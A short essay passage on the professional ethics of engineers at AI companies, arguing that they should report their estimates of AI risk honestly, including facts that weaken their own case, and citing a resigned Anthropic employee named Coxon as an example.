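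She should also tell the truth about the danger, including facts that weaken her own case. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although saying otherwise would have made his resignation look more justified. An engineer can tell people her estimate of the risk, how she reached it and whether she owns shares. A consequentialist would object if honesty lost her a job in which she was making AI safer. In that case she can decline to give her estimate, but if someone asks, she shouldn't say she isn't worried.
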